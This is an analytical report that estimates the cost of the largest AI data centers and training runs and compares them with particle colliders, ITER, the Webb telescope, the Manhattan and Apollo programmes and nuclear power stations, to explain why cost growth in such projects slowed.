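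In Bernstein's breakdown, AI chips account for 39 percent of the total cost and networking for 13 percent. Mechanical and electrical systems account for nearly a third, including about 6 percent for generators and turbines, 5 percent for transformers and 4 percent for backup power supplies. Nvidia's gross profit is about 29 percent of the total, or $10 billion per gigawatt. A company that designs its own chips avoids some of that, and Bernstein estimates that such chips cut the total cost by about 19 percent.

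Nvidia gave a much higher figure, $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought the company was looking ahead to later chips, which would cost more per gigawatt. An estimate from Foxconn, which assembles servers, supports his view. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that a site using Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each.

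| Estimate, billions of dollars per gigawatt | Computing hardware | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Blackwell chips | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Bernstein, Blackwell chips | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin chips | 32 | 15 | up to 47 |
| Nvidia | no split | no split | 50 to 60 |

The two columns for Foxconn are the number of racks multiplied by their price, and the rest of the total. On these figures, the newer chips account for the whole increase over Bernstein's estimate. Epoch AI applies the same $38 billion to every site because the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat over time. If Foxconn is right, that figure will understate the cost of sites that open in 2027 and 2028. Some of the difference between the estimates may also come from how they define a gigawatt, since it is unclear whether Bernstein's or Foxconn's includes cooling.

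### From Summit to Hyperion

In January 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Colossus has more than 50 times the performance of Summit, which was equivalent to fewer than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. Large machines around 2019 mainly served scientific research, and companies owned 40 percent of the computing power in their dataset that year. By 2025 companies owned 80 percent.

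Since then, sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each been the largest for a while. Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, as the largest. xAI is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI. Colossus 2 opened in stages, and Epoch AI estimates that it had the computing capacity of 280,000 H100s in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026. The latest estimate is 1.475 million.

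Meta plans to go further with Hyperion, in Louisiana, which has no computing capacity yet but should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

| Site | Date | Power | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2019 | no estimate | under 4,000 | no estimate |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 300 MW, with cooling | 200,000 | $7 billion, hardware only |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1,246 MW of IT power | 1.475 million | $47 billion |
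| Hyperion | planned for 2028 | 1,632 MW of IT power | 3.7 million | $62 billion |

The last two costs are the IT power multiplied by $38 billion per gigawatt. At Foxconn's price, Hyperion would cost up to $77 billion.

Epoch AI's power figures are estimates too, because owners rarely publish them. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans, which are usually visible in satellite images, works out how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the equipment inside. For a Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document, but it is less accurate elsewhere. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that uncertainty alone gives a cost range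 of $34 billion to $66 billion.

The ranking is therefore uncertain. At the start of November, Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 second, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should exceed Hyperion's planned power, reaching 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $86 billion. In 2025 Epoch AI had forecast that Fairwater would cost more than $100 billion and be completed in September 2027, so plans at this scale can be delayed or scaled back within a year.

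Newer sites also get much more computing power per dollar. The hardware in Colossus cost about $35,000 per H100-equivalent. Assuming hardware costs $26 billion per gigawatt, the figure is about $22,000 for Colossus 2 and $11,000 for Hyperion, or $14,000 if Hyperion's racks cost what Foxconn expects.

### Clusters and runs grow at different rates

Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 machines that were among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, between 2019 and early 2025. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year in constant dollars, and power demand grew 2.0-fold a year. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold. If these trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power.

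The cost of the largest training runs has grown faster, at 2.4-fold a year in the older estimate and 3.5-fold in Epoch AI's newer one. This is possible because a run's cost depends on how much of the cluster it occupies and for how long, as well as on what the cluster cost:

growth in run cost ≈ growth in hardware cost × growth in the share of the cluster used × growth in the length of the run

With hardware cost growing 1.9-fold a year, the last two terms together must grow 1.26-fold a year to produce 2.4-fold growth, or 1.84-fold to produce 3.5-fold growth. Neither rate can last on a single cluster. Once a 100-day run uses every chip, its cost can outpace the cluster's only if the run gets longer, and the run would reach a full year in less than six years at the lower rate or about two at the higher one. After that, training costs can grow only as fast as cluster costs, unless developers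 join several clusters.

The cost of the largest clusters may already be growing fast enough to close the gap between the two trends. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold a year. If hardware costs about the same per watt as before, the cost of the largest site has grown at the same rate. Hardware cost rose from $7 billion for Colossus to about $32 billion for Colossus 2 in 20 months, or 2.5-fold a year. The Colossus 2 figure is based on cost per watt, but the same method would put Colossus at about $6 billion, so the change of method doesn't explain the rise. Two sites are weak evidence of a trend, but growth of 2.3- to 2.5-fold a year is well above the rate that Pilz and colleagues found, and within the two- to threefold range of recent training runs.

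### The yearly charge

To compare a cluster with a year's spending, one has to turn its purchase price into a yearly charge. Dividing the price by the years of use is too simple, because the owner's money is tied up in the meantime and could have earned something elsewhere. The usual solution is to find the equal yearly payment that would repay the price with interest over the life of the asset. If the payment is A and the required return is r, the payment made after k years is worth A ÷ (1 + r)^k today. Setting the sum of n such payments equal to the price C gives

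A = C·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The fraction that multiplies C is the capital recovery factor. Here is the calculation for the one-gigawatt site, with a 10 percent return, chips that last five years and a building that lasts fifteen. For simplicity, it uses the chips' lifetime for the servers and network, and the building's lifetime for the land.

| Item | Price | Life | Factor | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
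| Servers and network | $26 billion | 5 years | 0.264 | $6.9 billion |
| Building, land and grid connection | $12 billion | 15 years | 0.131 | $1.6 billion |
| Operation | | | | $0.9 billion |
| Total | | | | $9.3 billion |

Epoch AI's own total of $8.5 billion is lower mainly because Epoch multiplies the cost of the servers by 0.24 to get an annual cost. At a 10 percent discount rate, that factor implies a server life of about 5.7 years.

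The annual cost of the site depends more on how long the chips last than on the required return, because most of the money is spent on chips. Halving the return to 5 percent would save $1.3 billion a year, while shortening the life of the chips from five years to three would add $3.6 billion. The return matters more for the building, because the payments on it over fifteen years add up to almost twice its price. The payments on the chips add up to only a third more than their price, because the chips don't last long enough for much interest to accumulate.

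### How long chips keep their value

Estimates of that lifetime vary widely. Epoch AI based its figure partly on the periods over which hyperscalers write off their servers, but it also tested lifetimes of three and seven years. At the rate of decline Cottier and colleagues assume, a chip keeps 38 percent of its value after three years and 20 percent after five. Instead of losing an equal amount each year, hardware worth $26 billion would lose about $7 billion in its first year and $2 billion in its fifth.

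The argument that AI chips have a short useful life is based on competition from newer chips. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, and Hyperion should have almost 2.3 million. An owner who couldn't get more electricity and kept the older chips would therefore give up nearly half the computing the site could do, even if those chips still worked perfectly.

A chip that is already paid for is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The electricity for an H100 costs around 11 cents an hour, against a rent of about $2 in 2025. If the rent fell by a third every year, in line with recent progress in price-performance, it would take about seven years to drop to the cost of the electricity. Long before then, the rent would be too low to repay much of the purchase price, so a chip can have a long working life and still be a poor investment.

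Recent rental prices support the longer estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 percent in 2026, although ageing chips should have become cheaper to rent. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus, by then equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If half of that was for Colossus, a year's rent would nearly equal the price of its hardware.

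But old chips command these prices because buyers can't get enough new ones. At a site like Colossus 2, the yearly charge above works out to about 90 cents per H100-equivalent for each hour of full use, so new hardware can supply the same computing for less than half of what an H100 rented for in 2025. If supply catches up with demand, rents could fall a long way. Five years is a reasonable middle assumption for a chip's life, but nobody has yet seen how chips bought on this scale hold their value in a glut.

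### One site, many runs

A training run can cost much less than the site it uses, because the owner can divide the chips between several jobs and customers. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming software, and Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. A developer that rents its chips pays only for the part of a site it uses. Grok 4's final run cost about $490 million, or 7 percent of the price of the hardware in Colossus.

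A run can use several sites at once, so its cluster can cost more than any single site. At the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, while the largest single site in the world had about 470,000. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread runs over several locations more often, since a 9-gigawatt site would be larger than any existing industrial facility. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, that a single leading run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach about 2.7 gigawatts, including cooling, so such a run would need that site and at least half of another like it. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the run would use about $120 billion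 of equipment and buildings, though only for a few months.

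## Colliders, fusion, space telescopes and crash programmes: what they cost and why growth stopped

Particle accelerators grew more powerful for half a century before their growth slowed. In the 1950s the physicist M. Stanley Livingston, who had built the first working cyclotron with Ernest Lawrence, plotted the beam energy of each record-holding accelerator against its year. Physicists have since extended his chart, and on a logarithmic scale the records up to the 1980s lie close to a straight line. As each type of machine reached its limit, a new type took over.

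A collider fires two beams at each other, which makes far better use of their energy than firing one beam at a fixed target. To show both kinds of machine on one chart, physicists convert the energy of a collision into the beam energy that a fixed-target machine would need for the same effect:

equivalent beam energy ≈ (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × rest energy of a proton)

The first cyclotron reached 80,000 electronvolts in 1931. By 1987 the Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago, was reaching 1.8 trillion electronvolts (TeV), equivalent to a beam of about 1,700 TeV hitting stationary protons. By that measure, beam energy had risen tenfold every five and a half years on average. The 13.6 TeV record of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is equivalent to about 99,000 TeV, 57 times the Tevatron's figure. On the old trend, physicists would have reached this energy by about 1997, but according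 to CERN the LHC reached it in 2022.

Magnets bend the beams around the ring, and their strength limits the energy:

beam energy in TeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in tesla × bending radius in kilometres

The LHC's magnets reach 8.3 tesla on a bending radius of 2.8 km, which gives each beam an energy of 7 TeV. Without stronger magnets, doubling the energy requires a ring twice as long with twice as many magnets, so the cost rises nearly as fast as the energy. The United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas around 1990. It was to have more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron at nearly 20 times the cost, according to the historian Michael Riordan in *A bridge too far* (2016).

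### The Large Hadron Collider

When CERN's member states gave the LHC final approval in 1996, they expected it to cost 2.8 billion Swiss francs. By 2009, Riordan notes, the figure had passed 4.3 billion. Neither figure includes the cost of CERN's own staff.

The accelerator and its underground areas account for 3.76 billion francs of the materials cost. Including staff, CERN's total is 6.51 billion. The detectors cost about 1.5 billion francs in all. CERN's total already includes 0.49 billion in materials for them, but part of that paid for caverns and other facilities, and it is unclear how much of it is also counted in the 1.5 billion. The collider and its detectors therefore cost between 7.5 and 8.0 billion francs, excluding staff at the other institutes.

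In 2025 dollars, the LHC cost about $5.8 billion in materials, $8.7 billion with CERN's staff, and $10 billion to $11 billion with all the detectors. These figures account for a rise of about 12 percent in Swiss consumer prices since the middle of construction and use the 2025 exchange rate of about $1.20 per franc.

### The collider that Congress cancelled

The SSC would have kept collider energies on the earlier trend in Livingston's chart. Its designers planned collisions at 40 TeV in a ring 87 km around, and extending the trend up to the Tevatron gives a machine of that energy in about 2002.

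GAO's *Super Collider Estimates and Germany's Industrially Produced Magnets* (1991) lists the rising cost estimates that the US Department of Energy gave Congress for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC): $4 billion in 1984, $5.1 billion in 1989 and $8.2 billion in 1990. GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the estimates were not all comparable, because some omitted costs that others included. It also found that the SSC laboratory had asked companies to bid for the magnets before building or testing a current prototype.

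In June 1993 a GAO director told Congress that the Superconducting Super Collider would cost more than $11 billion. *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993) started from DOE's official estimate of $8.25 billion and added $1.2 billion that DOE had left out, mainly for the detectors and for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring was ready. DOE replied that it had always omitted such costs from its accelerator estimates. The remaining $1.6 billion was the minimum cost of a three-year delay that the Clinton administration had proposed to spend less each year.

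These are current-year dollars, meaning that each year's spending is estimated at the prices DOE expected in that year. American consumer prices have risen about 2.2-fold since 1993, so $11 billion in 1993 dollars is nearly $25 billion in 2025 dollars. Because much of the spending was planned for after 1993, the whole sum can instead be treated as 1997 dollars, from about the middle of the remaining schedule, which gives $22 billion.

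The delay cost so much because a laboratory must pay its staff and overheads however slowly it builds. The SSC laboratory calculated that if Congress capped annual federal funding at $650 million, the project would take 18 months longer and cost $570 million more. With a cap of $550 million, the laboratory calculated that it would never finish, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. DOE officials objected that managers could reorganise the work to fit a lower budget, but agreed that this had limits.

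An invented example shows why a small cut can matter so much. Suppose a laboratory has overheads of $250 million a year at constant prices, and inflation is 4 percent:

work done in year t = budget ÷ 1.04^t − $250 million

With a fixed budget of $650 million a year, the laboratory can do about $4.3 billion of construction over 25 years, after which overheads use up the whole budget. With $550 million a year, it reaches that point after 20 years and can do only $2.8 billion. A 15 percent budget cut therefore reduces the cost of the largest machine it could ever finish by 36 percent.

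The SSC also fell short on foreign money. DOE had counted on $1.7 billion from other countries but had received about $15 million by December 1992, and it was confident of getting only $400 million by 1999. Texas promised $900 million and had delivered $400 million by the end of the project, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*.

The House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 in 1989 to build the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). Congress cancelled it in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion. *Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published within days of the cancellation, lists the rising cost, the federal deficit, the lack of foreign contributions and poor bookkeeping among the reasons. Hardly anyone in Congress argued that the physics was bad. Of the 113 newly elected representatives who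 took part in the key vote, 81 voted against the collider. Many had campaigned on cutting spending.

Riordan accepts most of these reasons but thinks they all arose because the SSC was too big for one country to build. The Reagan administration had launched it to restore American leadership in physics, so other governments could join only as junior partners. In early 1993 the energy secretary wanted President Clinton to ask Japan for a billion dollars. Memos made public in 2014 show that Clinton's advisers objected, partly because they cared more about Japanese aid to Russia.

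The LHC is a useful comparison because it also went over budget by more than half. CERN reused an existing tunnel and its older accelerators, while Riordan and his co-authors estimate that starting afresh in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost of the SSC. CERN's council usually works by consensus and did not vote each year on whether to continue the project. It also had firm commitments from more than 20 countries before it approved the full design. Since these differences all applied at once, the comparison can't show which one saved the LHC. Riordan thinks a 20 TeV machine, or a cheaper extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived in America, which is plausible but impossible to test.

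### The successor that CERN wants

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC) would have a ring more than three times as long as the LHC's. On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council named the FCC's first phase as the preferred next flagship, CERN Courier reported in *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). The Council has not approved construction. CERN expects the Council to be able to decide by 2028, and the machine could start up in the late 2040s, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026).

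The first phase would cost about 15 billion francs, or $18 billion at the 2025 exchange rate. Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* describes a plan in which the member states provide half and the European Union provides €3 billion. Private donors have pledged another €860 million. They include the entrepreneurs Xavier Niel and John Elkann, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation and a fund named after Eric and Wendy Schmidt. CERN had never before had private money for a flagship project. The pledge covers about 5 percent of the cost, and roughly 4 billion francs are still missing.

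The European Union's share is far from certain. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to paying for it from the EU's long-term budget. On 27 November 2026 EU leaders broke off a summit without agreeing on that budget, which will run from 2028 to 2034. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Merz* (2026), the latest proposal was about €204 billion below the original, but Germany and several other countries still thought it too high. In CERN's favour, China has postponed a decision on its own 100 km collider until 2030.

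The first phase would collide electrons with positrons to measure known particles more precisely. Even if CERN builds it on time, it will not extend the energy record, because its collisions would have much less energy than the LHC's proton collisions. A proton collider in the same tunnel would come later, so the gap in Livingston's chart is likely to last for decades.

### ITER and its missing bill

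ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets confine gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. A larger volume of gas holds its heat for longer, so physicists cannot reach that output by building a small reactor and enlarging it.

ITER's original price was around $5 billion, according to TechSpot. By 2010 the estimate had risen to about €15 billion, as a timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* shows. Dalton (2024), in *New Schedule For Delayed Fusion Project Sees Initial Operation In 2035*, called it a €20 billion project. The new plan ITER proposed that summer would add €5 billion, for a total of about €25 billion.

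No central account can confirm this figure because members contribute parts in kind. The ITER agreement gives each part a fixed value in a special accounting unit. If a magnet costs its manufacturer twice as much as planned, the member that ordered it pays the difference but receives the same credit. An overrun in Japan or India therefore need not appear in ITER's own budget. The Snowmass task force's figure of $65 billion under US accounting is higher partly for this reason and partly because its scope is wider.

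At the 2025 exchange rate, €25 billion is about $28 billion. This slightly understates the cost in 2025 dollars because the total mixes prices from different years. Nobody has published the yearly amounts needed to correct it.

Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have switched the reactor on in 2025 for a short test at low energy, followed by four more stages of assembly. In *The ITER Project*, its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi (2024), proposed dropping the test and starting research in 2034 with a more complete machine. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* quotes him as calling the test "really rather symbolic". His plan also allows time to test some magnet coils at their working temperature before installing them. ITER would reach full magnetic energy in 2036, three years later than planned, and begin using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for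 substantial fusion power, in 2039 instead of 2035. In November 2024 the ITER Council was still discussing the plan, though ITER (2024) was already working to the new schedule.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

The earliest estimates for the Webb telescope were as low as $1 billion, with a launch in 2007, according to an Associated Press article carried by Fox News. NASA launched it in December 2021. By then the cost had reached $9.7 billion, 95 percent above the formal baseline set in 2009, and the launch was more than seven years later than that baseline had planned, GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) reports. The baseline cost was therefore about $5 billion.

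In July 2011 the House subcommittee that drafts NASA's budget proposed cancelling the James Webb Space Telescope, citing its cost and poor management. The Senate wanted to keep it, and in November Congress agreed to continue the project on condition that development cost no more than $8 billion. NASA adopted a new plan with a total cost of $8.8 billion, including operation.

Webb was much further along than the SSC had been. By the summer of 2011, NASA's contractors had polished all the segments of its main mirror, while more than four-fifths of the SSC remained to be built when Congress cancelled it. This suggests that an unfinished machine is least likely to be cancelled when most of its difficult parts already exist, though two cases are weak evidence.

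NASA paid for Webb's overrun partly by taking money from its other work. In 2010 American astronomers chose another large space telescope, now called the Nancy Grace Roman, as their next priority, but NASA did not formally start the project until 2016, when Webb was nearing completion. An expensive project can slow the growth of its field in this way even if it succeeds.

In 2018 engineers found that fasteners on the cover of Webb's sunshield had come loose in a test. NASA moved the launch from October 2018 to March 2021 and raised its total cost estimate by $0.9 billion, or about $30 million for each month of delay. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) attributes the new estimate mainly to the longer schedule. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope Delivers Fascinating First Images* adds that independent reviewers had twice warned NASA that it was holding too little money in reserve.

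NASA's $9.7 billion is a life-cycle cost, covering both development and operation. ThePricer's *How Much Does the James Webb Telescope Cost?* gives an unofficial breakdown of $8.8 billion for development and $0.9 billion for five years of operation. It puts the European and Canadian contributions at another €700 million and 200 million Canadian dollars. NASA's share is about $13 billion in 2025 dollars, or $12 billion without operation, if adjusted for inflation from about 2013, the middle of the spending.

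### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

When the US government approved the Manhattan Project in 1942, it expected to spend $148 million over three years. It spent $2.2 billion over five, about 15 times as much. Apollo's cost was closer to its estimate. NASA estimated in 1966 that the programme would cost $22.7 billion, and the total for 1960 to 1973 was $19.4 billion.

Adjusted for consumer prices, the Manhattan Project cost about $40 billion in 2025 dollars and Apollo about $190 billion. A dollar bought about 18 times as much in 1944 as in 2025, and about ten times as much in the mid-1960s. Prices across the whole economy have risen less than consumer prices, and using them would lower the totals to about $32 billion and $150 billion.

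Estimates of peak-year spending depend even more on the method. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4 percent of the American economy and NASA's under Apollo at 0.8 percent. They calculate that the same shares of today's economy would be $122 billion and $244 billion. These amounts reflect the burden on the country at the time. Because the country has grown much richer since, adjusting only for inflation gives lower figures, about $16 billion for the Manhattan Project's peak year and roughly $60 billion for NASA's. NASA's figure covers all its programmes, not just Apollo.

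NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, because most of the cost of a crash programme is in designing the equipment and building factories, test stands and launch sites. After that, each additional flight is comparatively cheap. No new peak followed the landing because the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and NASA cancelled the last three planned missions in 1970 to save money. Similarly, the government had finished the expensive factories for the first atomic bombs by 1945. Spending on nuclear weapons rose again a few years later, when competition with the Soviet Union gave the government a new goal.

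### Five causes of a bend

A fixed public budget can slow growth even if no project is cancelled. Suppose a laboratory can spend $0.8 billion a year on construction, and each new machine costs twice as much as the last. A $4 billion machine takes five years, the next takes ten and the one after that takes twenty, so they open in years 5, 15 and 35. The record cost doubles in ten years and then takes twenty to double again, growing by an average of $0.4 billion a year instead of by a steady percentage. CERN is in roughly this position. Operating, maintaining and repairing the LHC also takes about 80 percent of CERN's yearly budget, according to CERN, so it cannot simply switch that money to a new collider while the LHC is running.

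Annual appropriations create a different problem, because a legislature decides each year how much money a project gets. The SSC's managers could not know what their budget would be in three years, and every vote gave opponents another chance to end the project. Long-term commitments reduce this danger, as the LHC shows, but they don't increase the budget.

Big scientific machines are also mostly indivisible. A collider can't produce collisions until its ring is finished, and a space telescope has to be complete before launch, so the funder can't buy half now and see how well it works. The designer can choose a smaller machine at the start, but in 1990 American physicists rejected a proposal to reduce the SSC's energy to 35 TeV because they feared it might miss the particles they were looking for. Riordan adds that they also had a political motive, since Congress might have asked why the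 United States didn't simply join the LHC if the SSC's energy were lower.

Long construction makes the other problems worse. While the SSC was under construction, the Cold War ended and the deficit became a much bigger issue in Washington. The pandemic and the repair of faulty parts both delayed ITER. A project that takes 15 years will probably span several governments, and the later ones may not share the original reasons for building it.

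Apollo and the wartime bomb programme stopped growing because they reached their goals, but this explains less about the other projects. Physicists found the Higgs boson, the LHC's main target, in 2012 and immediately wanted a bigger machine. But they no longer have such a definite particle to look for, which may make it harder to persuade governments to fund the FCC than it was for the LHC.

For colliders, the budget is probably the most important of these causes. The SSC laboratory calculated that a lower yearly budget could prevent completion even if the physics and design stayed the same. The project was already slow and expensive when annual votes led to its cancellation.

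### Did growth stop at a common price?

The table shows no common limit on cost. Governments paid $10 billion to $11 billion for the LHC and refused to pay $22 billion to $25 billion for the SSC, but they are still building ITER, which costs at least as much as the SSC would have. The Congress that cancelled the SSC also kept funding the space station, which was estimated in 1998 to cost $96 billion to develop and operate. AIP notes that the station supported far more jobs, spread over far more of the country.

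The cost per year varies less. In 2025 dollars, the LHC cost around $0.8 billion for each year of construction and Webb about $0.7 billion. ITER comes to about $1 billion a year if it starts research in 2034, though US accounting would more than double that. For 1994, the Clinton administration requested $640 million for the SSC ($1.4 billion in 2025 dollars), less than the laboratory needed to finish on time. The FCC's first phase would cost about $0.9 billion a year over the twenty years from 2028.

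Governments may therefore be willing to pay about $1 billion a year for a single basic science machine, almost regardless of its total price. Four projects are too few to establish this as a rule, and the crash programmes show that it does not hold when a government believes national survival or prestige is at stake. Nuclear power stations, which companies build to sell electricity, faced different limits.

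| Project | First estimate | Latest or final figure | Scope and price basis | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | 2.8 billion francs (1996), without staff | 6.51 billion francs | CERN's materials and staff; prices as paid | $8.7 billion; $10–11 billion with all detectors |
| Superconducting Super Collider | $4 billion (1984) | Over $11 billion (1993); cancelled after about $2 billion | Whole project with detectors; prices expected in each year | $22–25 billion |
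| Future Circular Collider, first phase | Still a proposal | 15 billion francs (2026) | Construction | $18 billion |
| ITER | About $5 billion | About €25 billion (2024 proposal) | Includes members' parts; mixed years | At least $28 billion; $65 billion under US accounting, not adjusted for inflation |
| James Webb Space Telescope | $1 billion | $9.7 billion (2021) | NASA's share, with five years of operation; prices as paid | $13 billion |
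| Manhattan Project | $148 million (1942) | $2.2 billion | All spending, 1942 to 1946; prices as paid | $40 billion |
| Apollo | $22.7 billion (1966, already under way) | $19.4 billion | Programme spending, 1960 to 1973; prices as paid | $190 billion |

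## Nuclear power stations: what they cost and why construction stopped growing

Nuclear power stations are a closer precedent for AI clusters than colliders or space telescopes are, because power companies expect their customers to repay the cost, while governments paid for colliders and telescopes with no such expectation. Nuclear power also grew quickly. America's nuclear capacity rose from 1 gigawatt in 1966 to 40 in 1976, doubling about every two years, but by then power companies were cancelling more reactors than they ordered.

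### What the latest stations cost

The four owners of Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, first expected to pay slightly more than $14 billion and to open them in April 2016 and April 2017. Schlissel (2022), in *Southern Company's Troubled Vogtle Nuclear Project*, put the total above $30 billion. That includes interest but not the $3.7 billion that the Japanese company Toshiba paid the owners after its subsidiary Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt. The second reactor opened in April 2024, seven years late.

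Comparing Vogtle with other projects requires excluding interest from its cost. Georgia Power, the largest owner, puts its capital cost at about $10.2 billion before interest. It owns 45.7 percent of the two reactors, which suggests about $22 billion for all the owners. Adding Toshiba's payment brings the total to $26 billion, or roughly $34 billion in 2025 dollars. The true figure may be a little lower, because Georgia Power agreed to bear more than its share of the late overruns.

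At Hinkley Point C in England, the French state-owned company EDF is building two French-designed EPR reactors. EDF's *Annual results 2025 management report* (2026) puts the cost at £35 billion in 2015 pounds, excluding interest, and the first reactor's start in 2030. The 2016 estimate was £18 billion, according to an AFP article on Space War. AFP's conversion of the new figure to $47 billion omits inflation since 2015, because it applies a current exchange rate to 2015 pounds. Digital Look's *EDF reports lower earnings after fresh Hinkley Point impairment* puts the cost at almost £49 billion after adjusting for British inflation, which is about $65 billion.

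EDF's reactor at Flamanville in Normandy is also an EPR. In 2006 the company expected to build it for about €3.3 billion in 2015 euros and connect it to the grid in 2012. EDF has since raised the estimate nine times, to €13.2 billion, and the reactor started up 12 years late. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, calculates a total of €23.7 billion in 2023 euros, including interest and expenses such as spare parts, the first load of fuel and preparations for operation.

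| Project | First estimate | Latest figure | Price basis of the latest figure | In 2025 dollars, without interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors | Just over $14 billion | Over $30 billion, plus $3.7 billion from Toshiba | Prices as paid, with interest | About $34 billion |
| Hinkley Point C, two reactors | £18 billion (2016) | £35 billion (2026) | 2015 pounds, without interest | About $65 billion |
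| Flamanville 3, one reactor | €3.3 billion (2006) | €13.2 billion; €23.7 billion in all | 2015 euros without interest; 2023 euros with interest | About $21 billion |

The last column for Flamanville includes the owner's other expenses but not the interest.

At these costs, it is hard to earn the money back. *La filière EPR* (Cour des comptes, 2025) estimates that EDF would have to sell Flamanville's electricity at €122 per megawatt-hour to earn 4 percent a year above inflation, and at €176 to earn 7 percent. At prices below €90, even 2 percent would be difficult. EDF refused to give the auditors its own estimate, saying the project was mainly meant to preserve French nuclear skills and prepare for more EPRs. A private company would find it harder to justify a poor return that way.

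### Thirteen plants at a fixed price

In the early 1960s, American reactors were small and produced expensive electricity. Larger ones were expected to cost less per kilowatt, but power companies didn't want to risk money on them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, also showed no interest in paying for them, and orders stopped. In 1962 a congressional committee set aside $20 million to help with two larger plants, which still cost about $180 per kilowatt after the subsidy, compared with $110 to $160 for coal plants.

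In December 1963 General Electric offered to build a nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for $132 per kilowatt without subsidy. Nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, so at that price a reactor was the cheaper choice. Under this turnkey contract, General Electric would design the plant, build it and get it through licensing for a fixed price, then hand it over ready to run. Westinghouse made similar offers. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) counts 13 turnkey plants in all.

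The buyers reported a total cost of $1.25 billion for these plants. An AEC cost model estimated the real cost at $2.33 billion, so the two vendors would have lost about $1.1 billion, or around $10 billion in 2025 dollars. Montgomery and Quirk call the plant-by-plant losses educated guesses at best. The model's estimate for Oyster Creek, for example, is $170 million. But Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, cites a contract price of $60 million and says that even critics of the industry put General Electric's cost at no more than $90 million.

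It is also unclear how much of the loss the vendors intended. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the plants as loss leaders that General Electric sold to gain the lead in a future market. In a milder version, the company's engineers expected to lose money on the first plant but break even over three, as they learned to build them more cheaply. Montgomery and Quirk point out that most of the trouble began after the vendors had signed the contracts. Labour costs, for instance, had been rising by about 5 percent a year but rose by 30 percent a year from 1967. The vendors probably intended only a small part of the loss. General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts in the United States in June 1966, and Westinghouse stopped at about the same time.

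### The rush of orders

Orders soared just as the fixed prices disappeared.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–1965 | 11 | 0 |
| 1966–1967 | 52 | 0 |
| 1968–1971 | 60 | 2 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 21 |
| 1975–1976 | 7 | 16 |

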